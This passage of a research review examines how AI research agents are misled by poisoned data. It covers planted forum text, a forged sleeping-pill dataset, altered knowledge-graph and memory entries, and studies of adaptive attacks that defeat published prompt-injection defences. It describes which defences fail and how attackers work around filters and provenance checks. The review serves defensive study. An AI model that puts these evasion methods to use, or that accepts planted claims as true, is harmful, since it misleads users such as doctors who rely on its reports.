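| Report named the invented entity | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, among runs the text reached | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a citation rate of 38% to 51%. That range matches the last row, which shows the share of reports that named the entity, counting only the runs that the added text reached. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named it.

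The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. A typical snippet had only about 25 words before the text was added, and all three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. But the attack also worked when the agents read whole Reddit threads. In that test, the researchers altered three pages per topic, and the added text made up no more than 4% of what the agents retrieved. In runs where the text reached the agent, 30% to 53% of reports still named the invented entity. The researchers did not test how long such text would survive moderation on a real platform.

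After Zhang and colleagues released an early draft, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that attackers were already targeting the forum and changed their practices. The researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM. The planted text reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10%) named a compound that does not exist.

### Blocking pages or looking for anomalies

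Blocking user-generated pages stops this attack because the planted text never reaches the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested blocking on Co-STORM with a list of eight domains. Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A model rated the reports 4.26 out of 5 on average for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, compared with 4.30 without blocking.

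The researchers conclude that blocking lowers the quality of reports, but the measured loss is tiny. They argue that the quality score mostly reflects how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience from forums. This is plausible, but they did not measure that loss. For the questions they tested, blocking may reduce quality only slightly.

Commercial agents already differ widely in how often they cite user-generated pages. On the same questions, these pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% (three of 748) of OpenAI's Deep Research's. Agents may read pages they don't cite, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's agent would resist the attack.

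A research agent that analyses data would lose more from a blocklist. Blocking open platforms such as GitHub and Kaggle would remove the tenth sleeping-pill dataset, but also any of the other nine that researchers had shared there. A list of approved publishers within each platform would exclude fewer useful datasets, though someone would have to maintain it.

The alternative is to keep the pages and look for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, could distinguish 300 snippets containing planted text from 300 ordinary ones. Such a detector can be scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best of three versions scored only 0.675, and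 only if lower perplexity counted as more suspicious. The planted text was more fluent than the ordinary comments, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have tended to discard the wrong snippets.

Comparing finished reports did not help either. Poisoned reports were more similar to clean reports on the same question than clean reports on different questions were to each other. This is weak evidence because reports on different questions should differ anyway, and two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. Still, a planted recommendation changes only a sentence or two, and a user would not normally have a clean report to compare against.

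### Do clean documents dilute a planted one?

If filtering is unreliable and blocking is too strict, another possible defense is to collect enough honest documents to outweigh a false one. Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents, tested this in *Poisoning the Well*, an undated blog post that also promotes the company's protective software. The test used 641 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult search questions, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

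When the researchers inserted a planted document directly into the search results, the agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of the questions. They then added one planted document per question to a collection of more than 100,000 clean documents and let the agents search for themselves. The larger model gave the attacker's answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%. With three less specific planted documents per question, it gave the attacker's answer to 18.5%.

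The clean documents therefore reduced the danger, but far less than one might expect from how many there were. In the test with one planted document per question, planted documents made up only about 0.6% of the collection. But a search tool returns the documents that best match the query, and each planted document in that test matched every detail of its question.

More genuine datasets on sleeping pills and hip fractures would help the doctor, because they would compete with the false one for a place in the results. A million more datasets on unrelated subjects would help little. In BrowseComp, planted documents face little competition from genuine ones. Even without planted documents, the larger model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, so it often had no correct answer to weigh against the false one.

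### When someone alters a trusted database

Choosing a trusted source protects an agent only while that source remains sound. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone alters a knowledge graph, a database that stores things and the links between them. The graph was in real use, and agents consulted it to answer questions about a body of software. Its entries, about 42 million of them, describe the software's functions and how they connect. The tool that agents used to read the graph could also write to it, so anyone with access to the tool could change the data.

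In the main scenario, three invented entries made it appear that the software cleaned users' input before sending it to a database, which would protect against a common type of attack. The cleaning function did not exist. The researchers asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 30 times each, whether the software had this protection. The models accepted the false entries in all 269 completed runs, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 added caveats in six of them.

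The wording of the question accounts for part of this result. When the researchers instead asked three of the models for an open-ended analysis, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. The quality of the forgery also mattered, since none of these three models accepted entries with suspicious names.

The simplest defence Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues considered was to give the agents' tool read-only access to the database. This closes one route for an attacker even if the model is misled, but false data can still enter through an administrator's account or the process that imports data.

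A record of earlier versions was less dependable. It helped models recognise new entries, but not falsified changes to existing ones. The three models tested accepted falsified entries in 97% to 100% of runs, even when they received both the old and new versions, because they took the change for a normal update. The "corrected" sleeping-pill file could exploit the same assumption. A version history shows that fracture records changed, but someone still has to check whether the change was justified.

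Access to a second source helped much more. When the agents could also search the source code, which did not contain the supposed function, two models never accepted the false entries without question, and the third did so in two of eight valid runs. Each model had at most ten valid runs, and the contradiction was unusually clear. But an attacker would also have to alter the source code, which usually requires getting past human reviewers.

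Instructions did much worse. Telling the models to verify all tool results had no measurable effect, and a general request to reconsider the evidence made each model reject genuine data as often as false data. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues propose attaching signatures that link every entry to the event that created or changed it, but they haven't tested this. Such signatures could expose an edit made outside the normal process, but not a false record that entered through it.

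### How much should origin count?

Some agents also store notes and past conversations in a long-term memory for use in later sessions. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested a memory system made by his own company. For each of 120 questions, he added three false exchanges to a memory of about 250 past exchanges. The false exchanges contained no hidden commands, but they reduced the agent's accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

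The content filter's test results support the main premise of the case for controlling sources. In a separate test, the filter caught 83% of hidden commands but accepted all 360 false entries. It could not have identified an ordinary sentence about someone's music playlists as false without information on how many playlists the person had.

The system also takes account of where each entry came from. It ranks entries by a score that includes

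score = wₛ × similarity to the question + wₜ × trust in the source + other terms

Entries from the user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and those from untrusted sources have a value of 0. If the other terms are equal, an untrusted entry ranks higher than a trusted one only if its similarity is greater by more than

0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

With the system's original weights (wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60), this margin was 0.175. The false entries were written to resemble the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, more than enough to overcome the penalty. Accuracy was 31.7%, almost the same as with no defence.

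Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%. But because similarity cannot exceed 1, an untrusted entry could no longer outrank a trusted entry with a similarity above about 0.46, even if it contained the exact answer.

To measure how the stronger penalty affects genuine evidence from untrusted sources, he removed the false entries and labelled the genuine evidence as untrusted. The agent retrieved none of that evidence for any of the 120 questions, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. With the same weights, false entries still made up 8.8% of what the agent retrieved from the poisoned memory, down from 20.0%. The penalty excluded all the genuine evidence labelled untrusted but only some of the false entries, presumably because the false entries matched the questions more closely.

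Real systems would rarely have all their useful evidence in untrusted sources, and Karunanidhi tested only one system. Still, a doctor's agent with a strong preference for hospital data could make the same mistake. If the only data on patients over seventy came from an unknown researcher's upload, the agent might never read them. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved material can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores, though he has not built or tested this. For example, a system that retrieves fifteen entries might reserve three places for those sources.

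The label can also become wrong. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a summary in its own words. If the memory system treats the summary as the agent's own note, the record that it came from an untrusted source is lost. The same can happen when a trusted tool repeats an attacker's text, or when several planted pages are mistaken for independent confirmation.

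Louck proposes recording the material's origin when the agent first stores it and applying the same label to everything derived from it. The agent may act on such material only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the relevant value or the user approves the action. No attack succeeded against this design in his tests. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that a confident tone can lead a system to trust an entry too much if it judges entries by content, and that trust based on origin resists this error. But Louck's guarantee covers actions such as payments and does not prevent a false memory from biasing an answer, which is the main danger in a research report.

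A correct label doesn't protect the agent if an attacker takes over a trusted source. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) notes that a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory can add false entries with valid signatures. Similarly, an attacker who gained control of a hospital's signing system could sign false fracture data, and the agent would accept the files until someone discovered the intrusion and withdrew the hospital's key.

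## Do agents fail to notice false data, or stop checking too soon?

Suppose the doctor's agent reports that the sleeping pill has no effect on hip fractures. It may have downloaded only the "corrected" file and stopped, so nothing it read contradicted the ratio of 1.0. Or it may have had the original file as well and reported 1.0 anyway. The doctor would see the same report in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the agent needs to keep checking, which an instruction can encourage and software can enforce. Another search would help little in the second, because the agent already has the contradicting evidence and doesn't use it.

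The provenance audit could have helped for either reason, because it makes the agent both fetch related datasets and consider manipulation. The most direct evidence comes from *DRNOISE*, a July 2026 benchmark in which the truth is always available but takes several steps to work out.

### One false summary among the records

The benchmark has 100 questions about invented business records. One asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to match supplier codes to names, look up the certificates, and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. Two separate sets of records lead to the same supplier, Brindle Components. The other questions require similar work, such as ranking candidates, joining tables or adding up costs.

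The researchers ran each question in two conditions. In the clean condition, the agent could search both sets of records and a large collection of background documents. In the noisy condition, the researchers added one document that stated a false answer outright. For the supplier question, this was a short trade-press review that named Orison Fabrication. It contained no hidden instructions, and the records contradicted it.

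The researchers also measured how often agents gave the planted answer in the noisy condition to questions they had solved in the clean one. They call this conditional deference, and "switch rate" is a shorter name for it. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Drop in points | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
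| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

A single document lowered the four strong models' accuracy by 66 to 88 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell little only because it had few correct answers to begin with. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on the clean task but switched answers at different rates, so accuracy on the clean task is a poor predictor of resistance. The drop also occurred in a different agent program, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%.

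GPT-5.4 often switched to the false answer even when the researchers presented it as a hedged, anonymous forum post. That format lowered the switch rate from 84.0% to 54.3% in the run they used for such comparisons. Presenting the false answer as an official audit report instead of a trade review made almost no difference.

The benchmark is harsh in that the true answer takes several steps to derive, while the false one is stated in a single sentence. In the sleeping-pill case, the agent can compute a risk ratio as easily from a genuine dataset as from the altered one, so the losses may be smaller.

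### What the agent had read when it answered

The researchers examined in detail one pair of GPT-5.4 runs over all 100 questions. The agent answered 81 questions correctly in the clean condition and 12 in the noisy one, and it switched to the false answer on 68.

The agent also searched less, averaging 4.5 searches per question, down from 7.1. The share of questions for which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%, though it retrieved at least one relevant true record for every question. It had retrieved a complete set for only ten of the 68 questions on which it switched.

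This fits with the agent stopping too soon, but it doesn't show that the agent lacked a refutation in the other 58 cases. In the clean condition, the agent got 81 questions right while retrieving a complete set for only 45, so an incomplete set is often enough. Ruling out a false answer can take even less, since a single late delivery would rule out Orison Fabrication.

The researchers therefore read three of the failed runs closely and judged them only by the text that the agent had retrieved.

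- In a question about a code name, the agent searched twice and got the same five documents both times. Nothing in them settled the answer. It stopped and gave the false name, although it had searched four times and answered correctly in the clean condition.
- In a question about company branches, the right branch had to have a battery system that was online in June. The agent had retrieved a record showing that the battery at the falsely named branch was under maintenance. It chose that branch anyway.
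- In another supplier question, the agent had retrieved enough by its seventh search to identify the right supplier. It had also seen that the falsely named supplier had a shipment due at 11:30 that arrived at 12:06. The late delivery appeared again in the ninth search, and the agent still named that supplier. It had needed only five searches to answer correctly in the clean condition.

Each explanation is therefore true of some runs. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate different situations, so the cases don't show how common each situation is.

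### How much an instruction recovered

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different kinds of help with the same questions.

| Help given in the noisy condition | Correct answers out of 100 | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite two records | 64 | 21.0% |
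| A true report in place of one set of records | 63 | 35.8% |
| All the records supplied directly, with no searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction told the agent to make sure its documents supported the answer and to keep searching instead of stopping at the first plausible answer. This more than doubled the number of correct answers, but the agent still got 72 questions wrong.

The instruction about summaries worked far better because it described the form the false data would take. It warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the agent to prefer the underlying records. A user who doesn't know what form the false data will take can't write such a specific warning, so the researchers don't present the instruction as a fair test of a defence. The requirement to cite two records contained the same hint in stricter language and did no better.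 Both instructions were still text that the model could disregard.

When GPT-5.4 received all the records directly and did not have to search, it answered all 100 questions correctly without the false summary and 91 correctly with it. The searching agent had switched to the false answer on 68 questions. At least 59 of those must be among the 91, because 68 + 91 − 100 = 59. GPT-5.4 could therefore reject the false answer on most of the questions it had failed, once it had all the evidence.

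The result suggests that a better way of gathering evidence could achieve much more than the general instruction did. It does not show that early stopping caused 59 of the 68 failures, because supplying the records spares the agent from choosing queries and picking out the relevant documents, as well as from deciding when to stop. The researchers give a similar caution.

### How the chance of stopping adds up

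The researchers also built a mathematical model of an agent that has met a false claim and not yet found anything to refute it. Before each further search, the agent may stop and answer. If it continues, the search may or may not bring it closer to a refutation. The model has three quantities:

- s is the highest chance that the agent stops at any point before it has a refutation.
- p is the lowest chance that a search makes progress, if the agent does continue.
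- m is the number of steps of progress that a refutation needs.

In the sleeping-pill case, m might be 3, because the agent would have to find the original version of the "corrected" file, download it, and compare the fracture records.

At each point, one of three things happens. The agent stops, with probability s. It continues and makes progress, with probability (1 − s)p. Or it continues and learns nothing useful, in which case it is back where it was. Only the first two outcomes change anything, so the chance of making progress before stopping is (1 − s)p divided by s + (1 − s)p. The agent has to do this m times, so with unlimited searches

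P(agent reaches a refutation) ≥ [ (1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p) ]^m

With p = 0.5, the formula guarantees these chances:

| Steps needed | s = 0.1 | s = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 55% | 89% |
| 6 | 30% | 79% |

If the chance of stopping is one in ten (s = 0.1), the guarantee over three steps is only 55%. Allowing more searches barely helps, because an agent that has already stopped can't use them. The guarantee with ten searches is 53%, almost as high as with an unlimited number.

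The model also shows why good results on clean data are weak evidence of safety. Suppose an agent always finds the truth when no false answer is present, and always rejects a false answer once it has refuted it. If seeing a false answer gives the agent a chance s of stopping at each of m steps, and every search makes progress, it will still give the false answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m. For three steps and s = 0.5, that is 87.5%.

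A verification prompt can lower s by making the agent less likely to stop. Software can set s to zero for a given check by rejecting the report until that check is complete. Making the truth easier to find reduces m. For instance, a signed link from every corrected dataset to its original would save the agent from having to search for the original.

None of these changes helps if the agent ignores the refutation. Let r be the chance that it reaches one, and ε the highest chance that it gives the false answer anyway. Then

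P(false answer) ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)r

GPT-5.4 still gave the false answer to 8% of the questions when it had all the records, so 0.08 is a reasonable example value for ε. With three steps and p = 0.5, the upper limit on false answers would be about 50% for s = 0.1, 18% for s = 0.02, and 8% if the software never let the agent stop early. But if the agent ignored half the refutations it reached, up to 50% of its answers could still be false however long it searched.

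These are worked examples, not estimates, because the researchers did not measure s, p or m for any agent. The formula also assumes that every search has some chance of making progress, so its guarantee does not apply to an agent that never looks for the relevant records.

### More searches that find the same falsehood

If early stopping were the whole problem, making agents search more should solve it. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested this with questions that an agent can answer by looking up one subject and then another on Wikipedia. The test left the original source in place and added up to eight reworded copies of a false claim. The agents ran on small open models and could normally make four searches per question.

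Yang and colleagues took the questions that three of these agents had answered correctly without the false copies, and split the runs by whether the agent retrieved the original source. The ranges below cover the three agents.

| | One false copy | Eight false copies |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that retrieved the original source | 53–72% | 20–31% |
| Switch rate in those runs | 27–39% | 25–34% |
| Switch rate in the other runs | 52–66% | 70–85% |

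Once an agent had the original source, eight copies of the false data misled it no more often than one. The copies misled agents mainly by filling the top search results and leading them to stop searching early. This comparison isn't controlled, since the questions on which an agent finds the source may be easier. Agents that had the source still switched to the false answer in at least a quarter of cases, so failure to use evidence was also a problem.

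Requiring or allowing more searches helped little. Search-R1, an agent that learned to search through rewards for correct answers, switched on about two-thirds of questions when it faced eight copies. When the researchers forced it to search for three turns, it still switched on 55.5%. Another agent switched on 58.6% of questions with its usual limit of four searches and 61.8% with a limit of eight. A prompt that warned a Qwen model about false material didn't lower its switch rate.

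According to Yang and colleagues, these agents either stop at the bare claim or go on to search for the false answer itself. Such searches have a low p in the stopping model. The researchers got better results by training a model to look up the intermediate subject in the question, which leads past the copies to the original source. The training lowered the switch rate with eight copies to 28.9%, but the agent still found the source in only about 26% of runs.

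Agents also waste searches when nobody has planted false data. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on questions that need long searches. Five of them made most of their errors because they had not found the necessary evidence. After an agent first found a document containing the answer, between 58% and 74% of its later search episodes added no new evidence.

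A software rule should therefore specify which evidence the agent needs rather than how many searches it must make. An agent could satisfy a five-search rule by looking for the "corrected" sleeping-pill data five times. A rule that blocks the report until the agent has downloaded the original version of any corrected file would be much harder to satisfy without learning something.

### When agents ignore their own results

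Evidence for the other explanation comes from agents that run experiments. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. The tasks ranged from routine simulations to identifying the metals in an unknown solution.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in a sample of runs as, for example, stating a hypothesis, collecting evidence or changing a belief. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample had 619 runs. On 25 of them, the model's labels agreed with human labels 95.7% of the time.

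| What happened in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored evidence at least once | 68% |
| It made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| It never changed a belief | 71% |
| It changed a belief because of contrary evidence | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These numbers are a reason to doubt that an agent will notice a conflict unaided. But ignoring a result once doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The agents ignored evidence most often in routine tasks (82% of runs), where they generally performed best, and least often in tasks that required them to test hypotheses (60%). Also, no one had planted false data in these runs.

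Ríos-García and colleagues also compared two kinds of scaffold, the software around the language model. In their statistical analysis of the agents' success rates, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the choice of scaffold for only 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds can't repair the problem and that developers need to train models to reason differently.

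That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. In one scaffold, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single text, while in the other it made tool calls in a structured format. Neither scaffold forced the agent to compare two results before answering, so the 1.5% is weak evidence about software that enforces a check. The researchers labelled the reasoning steps only in runs with the first scaffold, so the 68% can't show whether the scaffold affects how often agents ignore evidence.

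Their other experiment gives more reason to doubt enforced procedures. They started some agents with part of the record of an earlier successful run, including its tool calls and results. In routine tasks, one or two successful steps were enough to improve performance. In the harder tasks, a good start did not lead agents to finish the reasoning themselves, and they improved only when they received almost the whole run.

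### Seeing a result without working out what it means

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) studied why an agent might fail to use evidence it has, using simulated networks of 20 invented genes. Each network had one hidden fault, and the agent could change genes and observe the effects before naming the cause. Because the researchers knew every network completely, they could tell which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other possible ones.

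Where such experiments existed, agents ran at least one before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions, but they were right in only 30% of those sessions. Running more experiments didn't help. Models succeeded in 26% of the sessions in which they ran more experiments than they usually did, and in 29% of the rest. Early stopping can't explain these failures, since agents typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing decisive evidence.

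Gogleva and colleagues then gave seven models the full log of a session and asked which of two possible faults it supported. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when they were also told what results to expect from each fault. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, their accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. The models could find the decisive result in a long log, but they often failed to work out what results each fault would produce.

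The doctor's agent faces a similar task. It has both the original and the "corrected" file, and must work out what a real correction would look like. A hospital that had miscoded some fractures might change records for patients who took the pill and for those who did not. An attacker who wants the risk to disappear has reason to change only the records that affect the ratio. An instruction to "check for inconsistencies" leaves the agent to work out these predictions, which was the hardest part for the models. A checklist that states the two patterns would supply them.

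Pushing agents to find meaning in every difference is risky. When a result could not distinguish the two faults, models recognised this only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually favoured whichever prediction was numerically closer. An agent that does the same might mistake a harmless difference between two genuine datasets for evidence of forgery.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

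A suitable experiment would change only the evidence the agent has. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) is a useful example. The researchers gave search agents a wrong answer that the same model had produced earlier. In some runs, they put a page containing the right answer at the top of the first search results. In others, they put the decisive passage directly into the context.

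Agents often did not open the top page. Giving them the decisive passage instead of an irrelevant one raised accuracy by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, though these tests used only about 25 questions per model. Even with the decisive passage in its context, Nemotron used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs, so some agents fail by searching too long.

Researchers could let a research agent work until it has used the poisoned file and is about to write its report. They could then save that state and continue from it several times, with a different change each time.

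| Change to the saved run | What a large improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Software makes the agent keep searching, without saying what to look for | The agent had stopped too soon |
| Software adds the original dataset without comment | The agent could use the evidence but had not obtained it |
| Software adds the original dataset and asks the agent to compare the two | The agent does not make the comparison unless something prompts it |

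The results of the three changes would be more informative together than separately. If forced searching worked as well as supplying the original dataset, early stopping would be the main problem. If only the supplied dataset helped, the agent would need better searches, not just more of them. If the dataset helped only when the agent was also asked to compare, the agent would be failing to notice the conflict. If none of the changes helped, even an enforced check would not correct the false conclusion.

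Every version would start from the same saved run, so the results could not differ because some agents never found the poisoned file, which can look like resistance. The researchers would also need one version that continued the run unchanged and another that added an irrelevant dataset of the same length. Some of the altered files should contain real corrections, to show whether the agent was detecting forgery or rejecting anything that had changed. Nobody appears to have run this experiment on research agents with poisoned datasets.

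## Does a defence hold against an attacker who knows it?

The provenance audit's 8.7% rate of full or partial success applies to forgers who don't know about the audit. Real forgers may well know about it, because Gyevnár and colleagues released its instructions for anyone to use.

Researchers call an attack adaptive if its designer knows the defence and works around it. Adaptive tests measure something different from tests with a fixed set of attacks:

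fixed test = average success rate of the attacks in the set

adaptive test = highest success rate among all the attacks the attacker can find

The average success rate of attacks can be close to zero while the highest rate is close to one. Suppose the doctor's agent rejects every dataset with fewer than 100 downloads. If it is given 1,000 newly uploaded forgeries, it will reject them all, and the upper limit of the 95% interval for the attack's success rate will be about 0.4%. That figure is correct for those 1,000 files, but the first forgery with 100 downloads will get through. Further runs on similar files would narrow the interval but still wouldn't measure how often forgeries with enough downloads succeed.

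### Twelve defences against injected commands

The best evidence on adaptive attacks concerns prompt injection and jailbreaks, the latter being users' own attempts to make a model break its rules. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with a method suited to each. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

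| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: added text reinforces the user's task or the model's rules | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training: developers train the model on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering: a separate model screens text | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for the rest |
| Secret test: the system runs a hidden check for injected commands | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

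Two of the prompting defences had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. Against one of the training defences, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Against one of the secret tests, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew everything about it. In that case, persistent searching was enough for most attacks to succeed, and keeping the defence secret would have helped only a little.

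The researchers found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the prompting defences. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. A defence that survives an automated attack may therefore still fail against people.

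The attackers had large computing budgets, and the tests used different benchmarks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. None of the 12 defences worked like CaMeL, in which fixed policies block an action however the attacker words the text.

An attack can also be powerful without being tailored to the defence. SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore commands in retrieved data, had resisted nearly all attacks from a standard optimisation program. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack designed around the internal workings of such models. It succeeded 75% of the time on one protected model and 57% on another. The attacker had the model's weights and also knew the whole context, which someone who plants a dataset would not know.

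Much smaller changes can also weaken a defence. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand to make them less conspicuous, without changing the attacker's goals. The attacks' success rate rose from 6% to 21% against one defence, from 8% to 54% against another, and from 15% to 33% against a third. These defences evidently relied partly on how an injected command usually looks.

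### A perfect score on an easy benchmark

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues built two simple filters, or "firewalls", around an agent's tools (*Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025). One removes unnecessary private data from tool calls. The other, the Sanitizer, uses a language model to rewrite each tool result without suspicious instructions.

The Sanitizer reduced the success rate of standard attacks on AgentDojo from 58% to zero. The researchers claim perfect security on four public benchmarks, but in their results 16% of attacks succeeded on one of them, Agent Security Bench. They attribute this to the benchmark, which counts harmless tool calls as successful attacks.

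They found a more serious flaw in the same benchmark, which adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent has not chosen them. When they let an undefended agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. In AgentDojo, some planted text overwrote information the task required, so the agent would have failed even if it had ignored the attack.

The researchers then tried a series of stronger attacks on one part of AgentDojo, ending with attacks that adapted to the defence. The attacks' success rate rose from zero to 30% against the Sanitizer, and from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor, another filter based on a language model. The Sanitizer was clearly better, but both defences were much less safe than they had looked under the standard attacks.

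### A public competition

A defence can also look stronger than it is if researchers count every failed attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

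Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are not comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues, who measured attacks after optimising them. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and against Gemini in all 37. The number of successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

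Dziemian and colleagues also took 2,679 attacks that had succeeded and tried them on every model. Those that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, however. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

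The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. The researchers had also turned off any extra filters, and AI companies have since released newer models. Even so, the researchers conclude that training models to resist attacks is not enough. They call for system-level defences that would limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text out of its decisions about what to do next.

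### Does any of this apply to false data?

None of these experiments tested false data, and their success rates do not carry over to attacks that use it. The competition's participants saw at once how an agent responded, but someone who uploads a false fracture dataset doesn't know the doctor's question and may never learn who used the file. However the file is worded, it also has to contain false figures to support a false conclusion, and someone else's data may contradict them.

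In other ways, false data are harder to stop. A system-level defence of the kind Dziemian and colleagues want would restrict the agent's actions, but the agent can report a false risk ratio without doing anything forbidden. Filtering by wording would not help much either. According to Schlichtkrull, research on automated fact-checking shows that you cannot tell whether a claim is true from its form alone, especially if an AI system wrote it.

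The argument about measurement does apply here, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker plants. A low attack success rate on files made without regard to the audit is weak evidence about files designed to pass it.

Nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of a scientist persona, a provenance checklist or the full audit. The closest work is probably *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), which studies attacks that feed search agents false documents that evolve over time. One of its defences is a warning in the system prompt that lists strategies that have misled models and tells the agent to cross-check documents that match them. The list can only include strategies that someone has already noticed. The paper also counts an attack as effective if the agent becomes too confused to answer, so a defence can't score well just by making the agent suspicious of everything.

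*DRNOISE* tested a case where the defender knew what the attack looked like. Instructions that described the form of the planted document helped far more than a general instruction to verify, so much of the benefit of a written warning may depend on which side knows more about the other's plans.

An adaptive test of the audit would be fairly easy to set up because the audit is a published text file. A team would receive the file and try to get false datasets past the audit, using closed repositories like those in the original experiment. The most useful result would be a record of which checks the team could satisfy and how much work each one took.

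### Who controls the evidence?

Until someone runs that test, the best guide to how a defence would fare is who controls the evidence it relies on.

| Signal | Who controls it | What limits a forger |
|---|---|---|
| Stars, downloads and upvotes | Largely the attacker | Very little |
| The dataset's description | The attacker | Nothing |
| Papers that cite the dataset | Partly the attacker | Peer review and the moderation of preprints |
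| Plausible statistics | Partly the attacker | The figures must still support the false conclusion |
| Agreement with independent data | Whoever holds those data | The attacker would have to alter them too |
| A publisher's signature | The publisher | The attacker would need the publisher's key |

Popularity is the weakest of these signals. Gyevnár and colleagues note that three of their four platforms include the owner's downloads in a dataset's download count. Descriptions are no better, because the uploader writes them. In the experiment by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, models almost always accepted some falsified entries, including a label claiming that a security team had reviewed the code.

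A website's reputation is also weak evidence if strangers can add to its pages. According to the survey *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), attackers who make small changes to established forum pages benefit from those pages' search ranking and credibility. Filtering out new websites doesn't stop these attacks.

A check for plausible statistics is harder to assess. A forger who starts from genuine data can keep most of the file ordinary, but must make the fracture rates show no effect, because that is the purpose of the forgery. Comparing the file with the other nine sleeping-pill datasets tests those rates directly.

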